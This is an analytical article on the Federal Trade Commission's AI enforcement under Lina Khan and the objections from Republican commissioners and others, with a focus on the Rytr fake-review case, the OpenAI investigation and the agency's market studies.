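# Criticism of the Federal Trade Commission's AI work under Lina Khan

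## What the FTC did on AI under Khan, and who objected

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal law against deceptive and anticompetitive business practices. Lina Khan, a Democrat, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025, as chatbots and image generators became mass consumer products. Under her, the agency brought cases over AI products, ordered AI and cloud computing firms to hand over information about their dealings, wrote rules that cover AI-generated fakes, and published staff analysis of the technology. Congress passed no general AI statute in that time, so the FTC relied on decades-old consumer protection and competition laws.

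Commissioners of both parties backed much of this work. The disputes concern a smaller group of actions: a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool; an investigation of OpenAI; two market studies; and a staff post on open-weights models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, wrote the most detailed objections. Ferguson lost some of these votes, but he has chaired the agency since January 2025 and has had a large say in what happened to those actions.

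### How the Commission decides, and under what law

The FTC has five commissioners when every seat is full. According to the FTC, the President nominates them, the Senate confirms them to seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The President also picks the chair. A majority decides whether to issue a complaint or accept a settlement, so three commissioners can act over the objection of two. Democrats Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya held three of the seats from April 2024 until Khan left, and Holyoak and Ferguson held the other two.

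A commissioner who loses a vote can publish a dissent, and one who agrees with the result but wants to explain or limit that agreement can publish a concurrence. Some statements concur in part and dissent in part. These statements don't change the outcome of the case, but a dissent puts a legal argument on record for companies, judges and later commissioners. The tone is not always collegial. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter* recounts a clash over the tax-preparation company H&R Block, in which Khan and Bedoya wrote that Ferguson's positions "all point in the direction of undermining the FTC."

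Most of the legal argument concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception means a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. Congress set a three-part test for unfairness in 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

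Selling a chatbot that cannot do what its advertisements promise is a deception problem. Unfairness can reach conduct that involves no false promise, such as the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, which the FTC alleged had led to false accusations of shoplifting. The unfairness test leaves more room for argument because "likely to cause" requires predicting harm and the last part requires weighing harm against benefits, and both are harder to do for a general-purpose AI tool.

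Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement that a company accepts without a trial and usually without admitting wrongdoing. The Commission votes to accept a proposed order, takes public comments for 30 days, and then decides whether to make the order final. Ferguson has complained about how much weight the majority put on such settlements. In a passage that Auto Remarketing's *From the editor* quotes, he called the practice "an endlessly recursive legal loop" in which the majority tries out a new theory on a firm, the firm settles to get rid of the agency, and the majority then treats its own accusation as law in the next case. He has a point, because no judge tests the theory. A firm that thinks the theory is wrong can refuse to settle and litigate, but that is expensive for a small company.

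The FTC has two other tools for gathering information. A civil investigative demand is a compulsory request for documents, answers or testimony, similar to a subpoena. The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023. A 6(b) study, named after Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is a market study in which the agency orders companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law.

### The Office of Technology

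The FTC opened its Office of Technology, an in-house team of technologists, on February 17, 2023 (Orrick, *FTC launches Office of Technology*, 2023). The commissioners approved it 4-0, more than a year before Holyoak and Ferguson arrived. Khan said the FTC needed the skills to "fully grasp evolving technologies and market trends" while it pursued unlawful practices. Stephanie Nguyen led the office. She had become the FTC's chief technologist in October 2022, after working as a research scientist at MIT and at the White House with the U.S. Digital Service (Edwards, *FTC Creates Office of Technology*, 2023). Her staff came to include software and privacy engineers, data scientists, user experience researchers and investigative journalists.

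The FTC (2023) gave the Office three jobs at its launch. The Office would help with investigations, for example by analyzing data companies handed over and working out effective remedies. It would also advise staff and commissioners on policy work, including 6(b) studies, and follow market trends through workshops, research conferences and consultations. It could not bring cases or vote on them. Attorneys in the Bureaus of Consumer Protection and Competition built the cases, and the commissioners voted on them.

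Critics often criticized the FTC as a whole, and the public record makes it hard to link their criticism to a particular part of the agency. The open-weights post is the disputed item most clearly attributable to the Office, because staff published it in July 2024 on the FTC's Technology Blog, where the Office also published its research questions. Both market studies fell within the Office's advisory role, so it very probably contributed to them, though how much is less clear.

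The main source for the rest is an inventory of the agency's technology work since June 2021, which Nguyen presented on January 17, 2025 (the date comes from MLex's *US FTC technology office highlights key enforcement actions, remedies*, 2025). The FTC (2025) included the open-weights post, both market studies, the Rytr case and a complaint about a chatbot made by Snap, but not the OpenAI investigation. It also noted that its technologists work directly with the bureaus' attorneys. In the accompanying blog post, however, the FTC credited the work to "staff across the agency," so the Office's share in the Rytr and Snap matters is unknown.

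### The AI work in outline

The FTC (2025) also drew up a separate list of its AI work. These are the main items from the two lists, in order of date:

- March 2022: action against the company formerly called Weight Watchers over children's data from its Kurbo app, with an order to delete algorithms trained on that data.
- February 2023: launch of the Office of Technology, and a staff warning to businesses to keep their claims about AI in check.
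- April 2023: a joint statement on AI by Khan and officials of three other federal bodies, who committed to enforcing existing law against harms from automated systems.
- December 2023: a ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition.
- January 2024: a public summit on AI, and the start of a 6(b) study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers.
- July 2024: the open-weights post, and orders to eight companies in a 6(b) study of "surveillance pricing," the use of personal data to set individual prices.
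- August 2024: a final rule against fake reviews and testimonials, including those that AI generates.
- September 2024: Operation AI Comply, a group of cases over AI products and claims.
- January 2025: staff findings from both 6(b) studies, and the referral of the Snap complaint to the Department of Justice.

### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases, one of which (FBA Machine) it had already filed in June. Khan presented the sweep as ordinary law enforcement, saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

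| Company | What the FTC alleged | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" that could not stand in for a human one | 5-0 |
| Ascend Ecom | It promised passive income from AI-powered online stores and defrauded consumers of at least $25 million | 5-0 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for as much as $35,000, with no evidence for its earnings claims | 5-0 |
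| FBA Machine | It guaranteed income from stores using AI software, at a cost to consumers of more than $15.9 million | 5-0 |
| Rytr | It sold an AI tool that could generate false consumer reviews | 3-2 |

The three online-store cases involve old-fashioned business-opportunity fraud with AI in the sales pitch. In each, a federal court temporarily halted the scheme and put it under a receiver while the case went on. None of the cases depends on how a language model works, which helps explain why nobody disagreed about them.

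The DoNotPay case was more directly about AI, because the company's customers did get documents from a chatbot. DoNotPay told consumers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and generate valid legal documents in no time. According to the FTC's complaint, it had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's work, and it employed no attorneys. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of kinds of legal violation using only the customer's email address. The settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence.

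Both Republican commissioners voted for the DoNotPay complaint and explained why. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson said he was "happy to vote for this complaint" and called it a great example of Section 5 enforcement. He noted that a glowing quotation DoNotPay attributed to the Los Angeles Times came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosts for young people. He argued that consumers had lost money and had probably also relied on bad contracts and ineffective court filings.

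He said the FTC may act on AI when policing deception and unfairness, but "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone," and he warned against "panicked calls" for the agency to become the country's general AI regulator. He also did not want his vote to count as support for lawyers' monopoly on legal services. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of that monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly sold a less capable one.

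Khan signed Holyoak's shorter concurrence, the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). The two wrote that consumers can benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim about it, and that removing deception lets honest firms compete. They also hoped that AI would make many services cheaper and more convenient. So Khan and her two Republican colleagues hardly disagreed about false claims for AI products. Ferguson's limit is easy to apply when a seller lies about what a product does. It gives much less guidance when the seller has told no lie and the agency objects to what customers might do with the product, which was the question that split the Commission over Rytr.

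### The critics

Holyoak, a former solicitor general of Utah, joined the Commission on March 25, 2024, and Ferguson joined on April 2, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025). President Biden appointed both, though by custom the opposition party's Senate leader chooses the nominees for minority seats.

Statements indexed by the FTC show that Ferguson and Holyoak supported some of the agency's AI enforcement and opposed some of it. Ferguson concurred in cases against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, and IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software. Holyoak agreed with part of the Evolv case and dissented from the rest. Both dissented over Rytr and over the early findings on surveillance pricing, and both supported part of the AI partnerships report and opposed part of it. Holyoak was also willing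 to ask companies questions. In November 2024, Insurance Journal (2024) reported, she said the agency had to gather information about AI and children's privacy, and gave the example of children asking an AI service whether to go to the dance. By April 2025 she was warning that "misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation" could stifle the field. Law360's *FTC's Holyoak Wants 'Predictable' Regulatory Space For AI* (2025) reported the warning from a speech in which she also backed action against AI fraud.

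The Software & Information Industry Association filed one of the fuller objections from a trade group, a comment letter asking the Commission to withdraw the Rytr order (SIIA, 2024). Its nearly 400 member companies include AI developers, and they have an obvious interest in narrow liability for toolmakers. Even so, the association applauded the FTC's attention to AI and said the other four cases were "well within the scope" of Section 5.

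*Comments of TechFreedom at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Szóka and Jung, 2024), from a technology policy think tank, criticized how the agency worked instead. Andy Jung accepted that the FTC had acted against unfair and deceptive AI practices but called its guidance "scattered, un-centralized, and often informal." A business that wanted to read all of it had to go through more than two hundred results on the agency's website, and these were not always consistent. The press release on Rite Aid, for example, referred to AI facial recognition, but the complaint never mentioned AI. Jung wanted a single policy statement, with worked examples and a round of public comment. His criticism is fair and modest, since his proposal would leave every case in place. Berin Szóka, the group's president, accused Khan of making the agency more partisan than ever and asked it to stop work on any matter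 without bipartisan support, which would have ended the Rytr case. Technology investors and commentators in the press also objected.

### Who has run the agency since

President-elect Trump named Ferguson the next chair on December 10, 2024, as Techdirt's *Incoming FTC Chair* (2024) reported, and Ferguson took over in January. On March 18, 2025, Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats. Ferguson defended the President's power to do so, as did Holyoak in her *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025). Mark Meador, a Republican antitrust lawyer, joined in April. Holyoak left on November 17, 2025 to become interim US attorney in Utah, leaving the Commission with two members.

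The firings led to a Supreme Court case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the decision weakened the agency's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. Within days, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the Commission asserted there that Section 5 could override certain state AI laws, while conceding that the FTC Act does not expressly say so. This assertion is in tension with Ferguson's 2024 warning about the limits of what Congress had granted. The two can be reconciled, since blocking a state's rules is different from writing federal ones, but the Commission is still reading an old statute broadly.

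Some business critics say the FTC has changed less under its new leadership than they hoped. Palomarez (2026), in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, attacked Ferguson's proposed disclosure rules for personalized pricing. In July 2026, New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani chose Khan to run the city's Economic Development Corporation, according to Parks (2026), in *Mamdani appoints former FTC chief Lina Khan to manage city's business growth*.

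In December 2026 Ferguson is still chairman, and Meador is the only other commissioner. In November Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection work, to an open seat and withdrew an earlier nominee, the businessman David MacNeil. Godoy (2026), in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported that Mufarrige was due before the Senate on December 1, as the administration hurried to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January. He would be the third Republican on a Commission that has had no Democrat since March 2025.

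## The Rytr case: is an AI writing tool unlawful because it could produce fake reviews?

Rytr was the only company in Operation AI Comply that the FTC did not accuse of making false claims. The agency argued instead that Rytr had sold other people a way to lie. The reach of Section 5 in such a case matters to most makers of generative AI, because a program that writes convincing text will do so for dishonest customers as well as honest ones.

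### The tool and the settlement

Rytr sells a writing assistant with 43 "use cases," such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. A subscription costs $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited output. The company took in $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. In April 2021 it added a use case called "Testimonial & Review." According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, entered a few words, and got up to three reviews. The model supplied most of the detail. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," the tool wrote as a delighted dog owner whose "pup has been smelling better than ever."

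From Rytr's records, the FTC counted 24 subscribers who had used the feature to generate over 10,000 reviews each, 114 who had generated over 1,000 and 630 who had generated over 100. One produced more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. It is hard to think of an honest reason for any of this. But the FTC did not allege that anyone had published any of the reviews. It also did not say how many people used the feature in total, so readers of the complaint cannot tell whether the heavy users were typical.

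The FTC brought two charges. The first was that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, which violates Section 5 under the means-and-instrumentalities theory. The second was unfairness. The FTC argued that the tool would probably flood the market with fake reviews, that shoppers could not tell them from real ones, and that honest businesses would lose sales. It also claimed that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use," and much of the later argument was about that phrase. *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, treated both charges as a departure for the agency.

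The settlement terms, which the FTC published in the Federal Register (2024), barred Rytr from advertising or selling any service that was dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials or promoted for that purpose. The order would last 20 years and require Rytr to file reports and keep records, but it included no fine. Rytr's other tools stayed on sale. The contact for the case was the advertising division of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, so criticism of the case applies mainly to that bureau and the three commissioners who voted for it, and much less to the Office of Technology.

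### Ferguson on supplying the means to deceive

Deception normally requires a misleading statement or omission, and Rytr had made none. The FTC instead used a theory that goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.*, a 1922 Supreme Court decision. Winsted had falsely labeled its clothing as wool, but argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Court disagreed, because Winsted had given those shops the means to defraud their customers.

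Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, sorted the cases that followed into two kinds. In the first, a firm supplies a product that is deceptive in itself or has no use apart from breaking the law. Examples are mislabeled art and punch boards, the game boards that retailers used to run illegal lotteries as sales promotions. In the second, a firm produces misleading marketing material that someone further down the chain repeats to consumers. For example, the organizers of a pyramid scheme are liable for the false claims they give recruits, even if they never meet the people who lose money.

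Ferguson thought Rytr fit neither description. The company had made no false statements for others to repeat, and a customer could use its tool to draft an accurate review. He argued that if selling a tool that could be misused were illegal, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

The pencil comparison is weaker than it looks because a pencil adds nothing to the content of a lie, whereas Rytr's tool made up the happy dog. Ferguson had closer comparisons from copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held that selling the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television broadcasts, was lawful because the machine was capable of substantial noninfringing uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the makers of file-sharing software lost, even though their software had lawful uses, because they had distributed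 it intending to promote infringement. Neither case interprets Section 5, but together they support his view that the seller's state of mind should matter when a product has both honest and dishonest uses.

Ferguson conceded that he "might agree" with the decision to file the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, or almost none, since courts had upheld FTC orders against punch boards on that ground. On this point, the two sides disagreed more about the facts than the law. Ferguson thought it obvious that people would use the tool for honest reviews, because writing a good one takes time and effort. He gave no evidence that anyone had done so, and the FTC gave little evidence about the ordinary, low-volume user.

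### What Rytr knew

Ferguson argued that when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, its seller is liable only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm that misled buyers about who had made its clocks. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

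Ferguson could also point to the FTC's own recent practice. The first version of its proposed rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies would have punished suppliers of the means of impersonation regardless of what they knew. After commenters objected, the FTC proposed a narrower version in early 2024 that covered only suppliers who "knew or had reason to know" how customers would use their goods or services.

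Khan's example from that rulemaking has the same limit. She described the developer of a tool designed to make deepfakes of tax officials, who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use it to deceive people about their taxes. SIIA quoted this against her, arguing that her hypothetical tool was built for deception and Rytr's was not. That overstates the difference, because Rytr's feature routinely invented personal experiences. Still, the FTC never alleged that Rytr, like Khan's developer, should have known what its customers were doing.

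How much the omission matters depends on the standard of knowledge, and Ferguson was inconsistent about it. He began with "knows, or has reason to know" but ended by requiring proof that a defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's wrongdoing. The FTC probably had no case under the stricter second standard, but it might have had a good one under the first, since the evidence of bulk use came from Rytr's own records. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr met either standard, citing those records and adding that Rytr must have understood that its product was inventing anecdotes.

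A "reason to know" standard can become a duty to watch every customer. TechFreedom raised this worry about the impersonation proposal in *FTC Impersonation Rule Unworkable, Violates Section 230*, asking the FTC to make clear that AI developers have no general monitoring obligation, because only the largest firms could bear one. The worry is reasonable for a general chatbot but has less force here, because a company can notice an account that produces 39,200 reviews in a month without reading anyone's prompts.

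### Premature regulation and free speech

The FTC may issue a complaint only if doing so serves the public interest, and Ferguson gave two reasons why the Rytr complaint did not. The first was that the agency's "aggressive move into AI regulation is premature." He wrote that neither the technology's critics nor its promoters really understood its potential, which was "a reason to stay our hand." He argued that people who lie with AI should face the same punishment as those who use "quill and parchment," but that the FTC should not "bend the law to get at AI."

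This argument is about AI in general and doesn't settle much about Rytr. Fake reviews are an old fraud, and the FTC could judge whether a review generator helps people commit it without taking a view on the future of AI. The order covered one type of service from one company. Ferguson's worry makes more sense when applied to the legal theory, since other developers would read the complaint to learn what they might be liable for.

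His second reason was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate the tools people use to speak. He argued that the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. Consumer Reports replied that companies have no constitutional right to engage in deceptive or unfair practices, and that the most obvious use of Rytr's feature was illegal. That answers his objection for fake reviews, but it doesn't address the unknown number of honest users who also lost the tool.

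### Holyoak on injury and benefits

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness charge. She objected first that the injury was speculative, because an unposted draft harms no shopper and the FTC had "no evidence that a single draft review was posted." She said the agency had assumed that users copied the drafts without checking them, and asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it intended that. In a footnote, she accepted that some of the heavy users' drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used."

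The statute's wording did not require the FTC to show that a fake review had been published. The unfairness test covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, and the words "is likely to cause" would be pointless if the agency had to wait for the harm. Consumer Reports made this argument, but cited a provision on foreign commerce instead of the unfairness test. Courts usually state the means-and-instrumentalities theory in similarly loose terms, referring to means by which others "may deceive the public."

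The lack of a known example of a posted fake review still matters as evidence. The tool was on the market for about three years, and the FTC had the text of at least some of its output, which it could have searched for on review sites. Commissioners can see what their staff have gathered, and neither dissenter knew of an example. But someone who generates thousands of reviews for what looks like their own business very probably means to post some of them. The FTC's reading of "likely" was sound and its inference about a few dozen accounts was strong, but it had much less support for its claim about the tool as a whole.

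Holyoak also objected that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. She argued that it saved time and might lead people to post useful reviews they would not otherwise have written. Even an inaccurate draft could help. For example, a dog owner who read an invented line about reduced shedding might remember that the dog was shedding more, and say so. She also saw value in a single subscription with unlimited use of every tool, and pointed out that Rytr did not sell unlimited review generation separately.

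These benefits are plausible for someone writing one review, but they don't matter to someone writing ten thousand. Consumer Reports doubted that they would help even the person writing one. An honest user would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones, which leaves little reason to start with the tool. The four easy steps in which Rytr's website had promised "candid testimonials" did not include editing.

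Holyoak thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because it removed a neutral service when the problem was misuse by some customers. She also criticized the FTC for using settlements to advance claims that a court would be "highly unlikely to credit." She wrote that other companies watch these settlements and may change what they do for fear that the FTC will pursue them next.

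### The public comments

The FTC answered eight comments on the proposed order, four against it and four in favor. The opponents were SIIA, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an anonymous commenter and TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. According to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, TechNet argued that the FTC had not accused Rytr of knowing about fake reviews, and that the precedent could expose makers of word processors and graphics editors. In the FTC's summary, Andreessen Horowitz objected to holding a company liable merely for offering a service that others could use to deceive.

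SIIA asked what separated the review feature from Rytr's "Email" feature, which could write a fake review just as easily. Consumer Reports had the best answer, arguing that a company's duty to prevent abuse should depend on how likely the product's design makes that abuse and how much prevention would cost. It had asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington and got them. But it accepted that a general chatbot is a harder case, because its developer cannot foresee every abuse at low cost and restrictions may block good uses. Rytr had built a narrow feature that asked users for almost no facts and made up the rest. This gives a workable line between Rytr's review feature and a general chatbot. It also means that the ban would do little to reduce the number of fake reviews, since customers could get them elsewhere.

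The closest precedent Consumer Reports found was Qchex, an online service that let customers create checks for any bank account number without proving that they controlled the account. The FTC sued, and a court shut the service down in 2009. Qchex is a much better comparison than pencils, and neither Ferguson nor Holyoak discussed it. It differs from Rytr in that fraudsters had already drawn checks on other people's accounts, so the FTC did not have to predict the injury.

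Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, argued that customers bought the feature because it fabricated reviews. It wrote that consumers have no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews, and that Rytr's marketing seemed to be aimed at companies and marketers. A coalition of consumer and privacy groups wanted the order to also limit output when a prompt showed clear signs of abuse, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024). The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to add impact assessments and records of training data.

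### The majority's reply

The majority made the order final on December 16, 2024, without changes. The FTC (2024) gave all four opponents the same answer in its letters to commenters. It stressed that the tool could produce unlimited, detailed reviews from little input, and it repeated the figures for the heaviest users, including one who had generated reviews for garage door repair companies around the country. It said the case was "narrowly focused" on these facts and did not mean that any company offering a review generator was breaking the law.

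This is a fair reply to the pencil argument, because no pencil maker has records like Rytr's. However, it does not answer the points about knowledge and publication. The figures could have supported a claim that Rytr had reason to know what was going on, but the majority never made that claim. The letters described the reviews as fake "if posted online thereafter," which leaves open whether anyone had posted them.

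The claim of narrowness is only half right. The order bound a single company, but it banned that company from the whole category of service, however carefully designed. The majority told supporters of the case that the ban covered other review tools Rytr might offer, not just the one in the complaint. If the problems were volume and minimal input, capping output and requiring users to supply their own experiences would have dealt with both. The coalition had suggested restricting bulk generation in addition to the ban, but such restrictions would have worked better in place of it.

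### The order set aside

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Meador voted 2-0 to cancel the Rytr order. This was the first FTC action to implement the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The law firm Hogan Lovells stressed how unusual the step was in its account, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

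The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it. It reopened the Rytr order on public interest grounds. Rytr consented and waived the usual notice procedure, so neither party had a reason to defend the order.

The two commissioners largely adopted the 2024 dissents. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they recognized three situations in which the means-and-instrumentalities theory applies: a firm supplies deceptive marketing material, supplies an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break the law. They found that the complaint fit none of them. They wrote that it also failed the unfairness test because it showed neither likely injury nor any proper weighing of benefits. They concluded that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, since an order with no underlying violation protects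 nobody.

Their argument about knowledge was strong, since the 2024 majority had left that gap open. Other parts of their reasoning are weak. They wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review," but the paragraph they cited describes only a tool that generates genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. They did not name any product that the order had held back, and Rytr had stopped offering the feature before the FTC announced the settlement. Their finding that the order burdened innovation therefore rests entirely on the legal argument.

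In the FTC's announcement of the decision, its consumer protection chief, Mufarrige, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used" in a problematic way. The 2024 majority had made the narrower claim that deception was probably the feature's only use.

The set-aside order leaves the means-and-instrumentalities theory in place. Under the order, "reason to know" is enough, which is easier for the agency to meet than the stricter of the two standards in Ferguson's dissent. A later Commission could sue a toolmaker with records like Rytr's if it alleged what the company should have learned from them.

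In *The Growing AI Conundrum*, Truth in Advertising backed the case but called the dissenters' points "worthy of consideration." After the reversal, it added an entry, *Rytr*, to its online timeline that repeats the FTC's reasons without comment. No court has ruled on either view, because Rytr agreed to the settlement in 2024 and to its cancellation in 2025. Ferguson's reading of Section 5 therefore rests on an uncontested order, although he had criticized his colleagues for making law through uncontested settlements.

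## Investigations and market studies of AI companies

Ferguson and Holyoak opposed the Rytr case outright but supported most of the FTC inquiries into AI companies that they voted on. They usually objected to staff's conclusions or to when the majority published them. The main exception was a complaint about Snap's chatbot. A senator made the broadest challenge to the agency's authority after the FTC began investigating OpenAI.

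### The demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, which the Washington Post obtained and published. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counted 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had violated Section 5 by mishandling users' data or by harming consumers, including by damaging their reputations when ChatGPT made false statements about them.

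The FTC's questions about data were fairly ordinary. It asked how many people had been affected by a March 2023 bug that let some ChatGPT users see payment information and parts of other people's chat histories, and what OpenAI had done about it. In a newer line of questioning, about reputation, the agency asked for all complaints about false or disparaging statements and for the way OpenAI decided whether someone was a public figure. In one case described in *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023), ChatGPT had accused a lawyer of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska that never took place. The FTC also asked for a list of times OpenAI had held back a model because of safety risks.

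*ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about the leak but promised to cooperate and said he was confident that the company followed the law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, accepted that the FTC oversees data security and misrepresentation but doubted that it could "police defamation or the contents of ChatGPT's results." Zakrzewski's story misidentified his group as the Chamber of Commerce, a separate organization.

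Kovacevich's doubt was reasonable. Mintz cited a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly as a precedent for reputational harm. Eli Lilly had allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people using Prozac, but leaking true, private information is different from a chatbot making up an accusation. The FTC would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had led people to trust ChatGPT's answers more than they should. The agency asked for any research on how well consumers understood the tool's accuracy, so it may have been considering a deception case of this kind.

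Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in a September 2023 letter to Khan, arguing that the FTC was trying to regulate AI without authority from Congress. He wrote that the agency had traditionally acted on the harm caused by a product's use, not on the product's design, and he compared its new approach to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also objected to the FTC's questions about "disinformation" and "harms of representation," two terms from OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4, and about users who wrote prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters. He thought all of this threatened free speech.

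Cruz was right that Congress had not told the FTC to police disinformation. His worry about users was also fair, because people test a chatbot's filters for many innocent reasons. But he demanded more of the FTC than the law does. He asked Khan for the evidence that gave the FTC reason to believe OpenAI had violated Section 5. The statute he cited requires only reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to a violation, since the purpose of a demand is to gather evidence. OpenAI plainly had information about its own data leak.

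Khan generally answered that the FTC was applying existing law. In the April 2023 joint statement, officials from the FTC, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wrote that their existing powers "apply to the use of automated systems." That month, Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said being innovative was "not a license to be reckless." Zakrzewski reported that he also said the agency was prepared to be "nimble" in getting ahead of emerging threats.

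Khan was less careful at a House hearing on the day the OpenAI story broke. She said ChatGPT and similar services were taking in a huge trove of data with "no checks on what type of data is being inserted," according to ETCentric. That remark helps Cruz's case because it is a complaint about a whole industry, and a lack of checks on training data does not by itself violate Section 5.

No result of the investigation has become public. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it could have dropped this one without telling anyone.

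### The resolution on AI investigations

In November 2023 the Commission made it easier for FTC staff to issue compulsory demands in AI investigations. Staff can issue these demands only under a Commission resolution. The Commission voted 3-0 to approve an "omnibus" resolution, which covers a whole subject in advance so that staff do not need a new resolution for each investigation. It applies to products and services that use AI or are claimed to use or detect it. Mintz's *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* describes the resolution as giving staff extended authority over emerging AI threats.

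No commissioner dissented from the resolution, but the FTC had no Republican commissioners at the time. Two months earlier, Cruz had asked whether the Commission had voted on the OpenAI demand or relied on an omnibus resolution. It was a good question, because an omnibus resolution removes one point at which a minority commissioner could object to an investigation. But it doesn't make any new conduct illegal, and a company can still ask the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand. This resolution was also due to last ten years, so the Democrats' successors would be able to use it too.

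### The social media report

Ferguson and Holyoak set out their views on AI policy most fully in September 2024, when the FTC published a staff report on nine social media and video services, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The report came from a 6(b) study the agency began in December 2020, under President Trump. Venable's *Amid Pushback, the FTC Issues Anticipated Report on Data Practices* (2024) noted that all five commissioners voted to release it. Most of the report was about privacy, but staff also examined how the platforms used AI to choose what people saw. They found the companies' testing and monitoring of AI inconsistent and insufficient, according to Mintz (2024), and called for federal legislation.

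Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, praised the privacy findings but dissented from the part on AI. His best point was that staff had not identified any gap in current law. He argued that contract, credit and civil rights laws already protect people from unlawful decisions, and that it should usually make no difference whether a person or a program made them. He wanted the FTC to enforce existing laws when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not."

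His other arguments were weaker. He compared criticizing platforms for showing people engaging content to blaming a florist for selling roses on Valentine's Day. But he also accepted that heavy social media use had damaged the health of huge numbers of American teenagers, and selling roses does no comparable harm. He opposed giving more power to companies' AI safety teams because, he said, such teams had caused Google's Gemini to draw a Southeast Asian woman as pope, but one embarrassing product launch is weak evidence against testing recommendation systems for errors.

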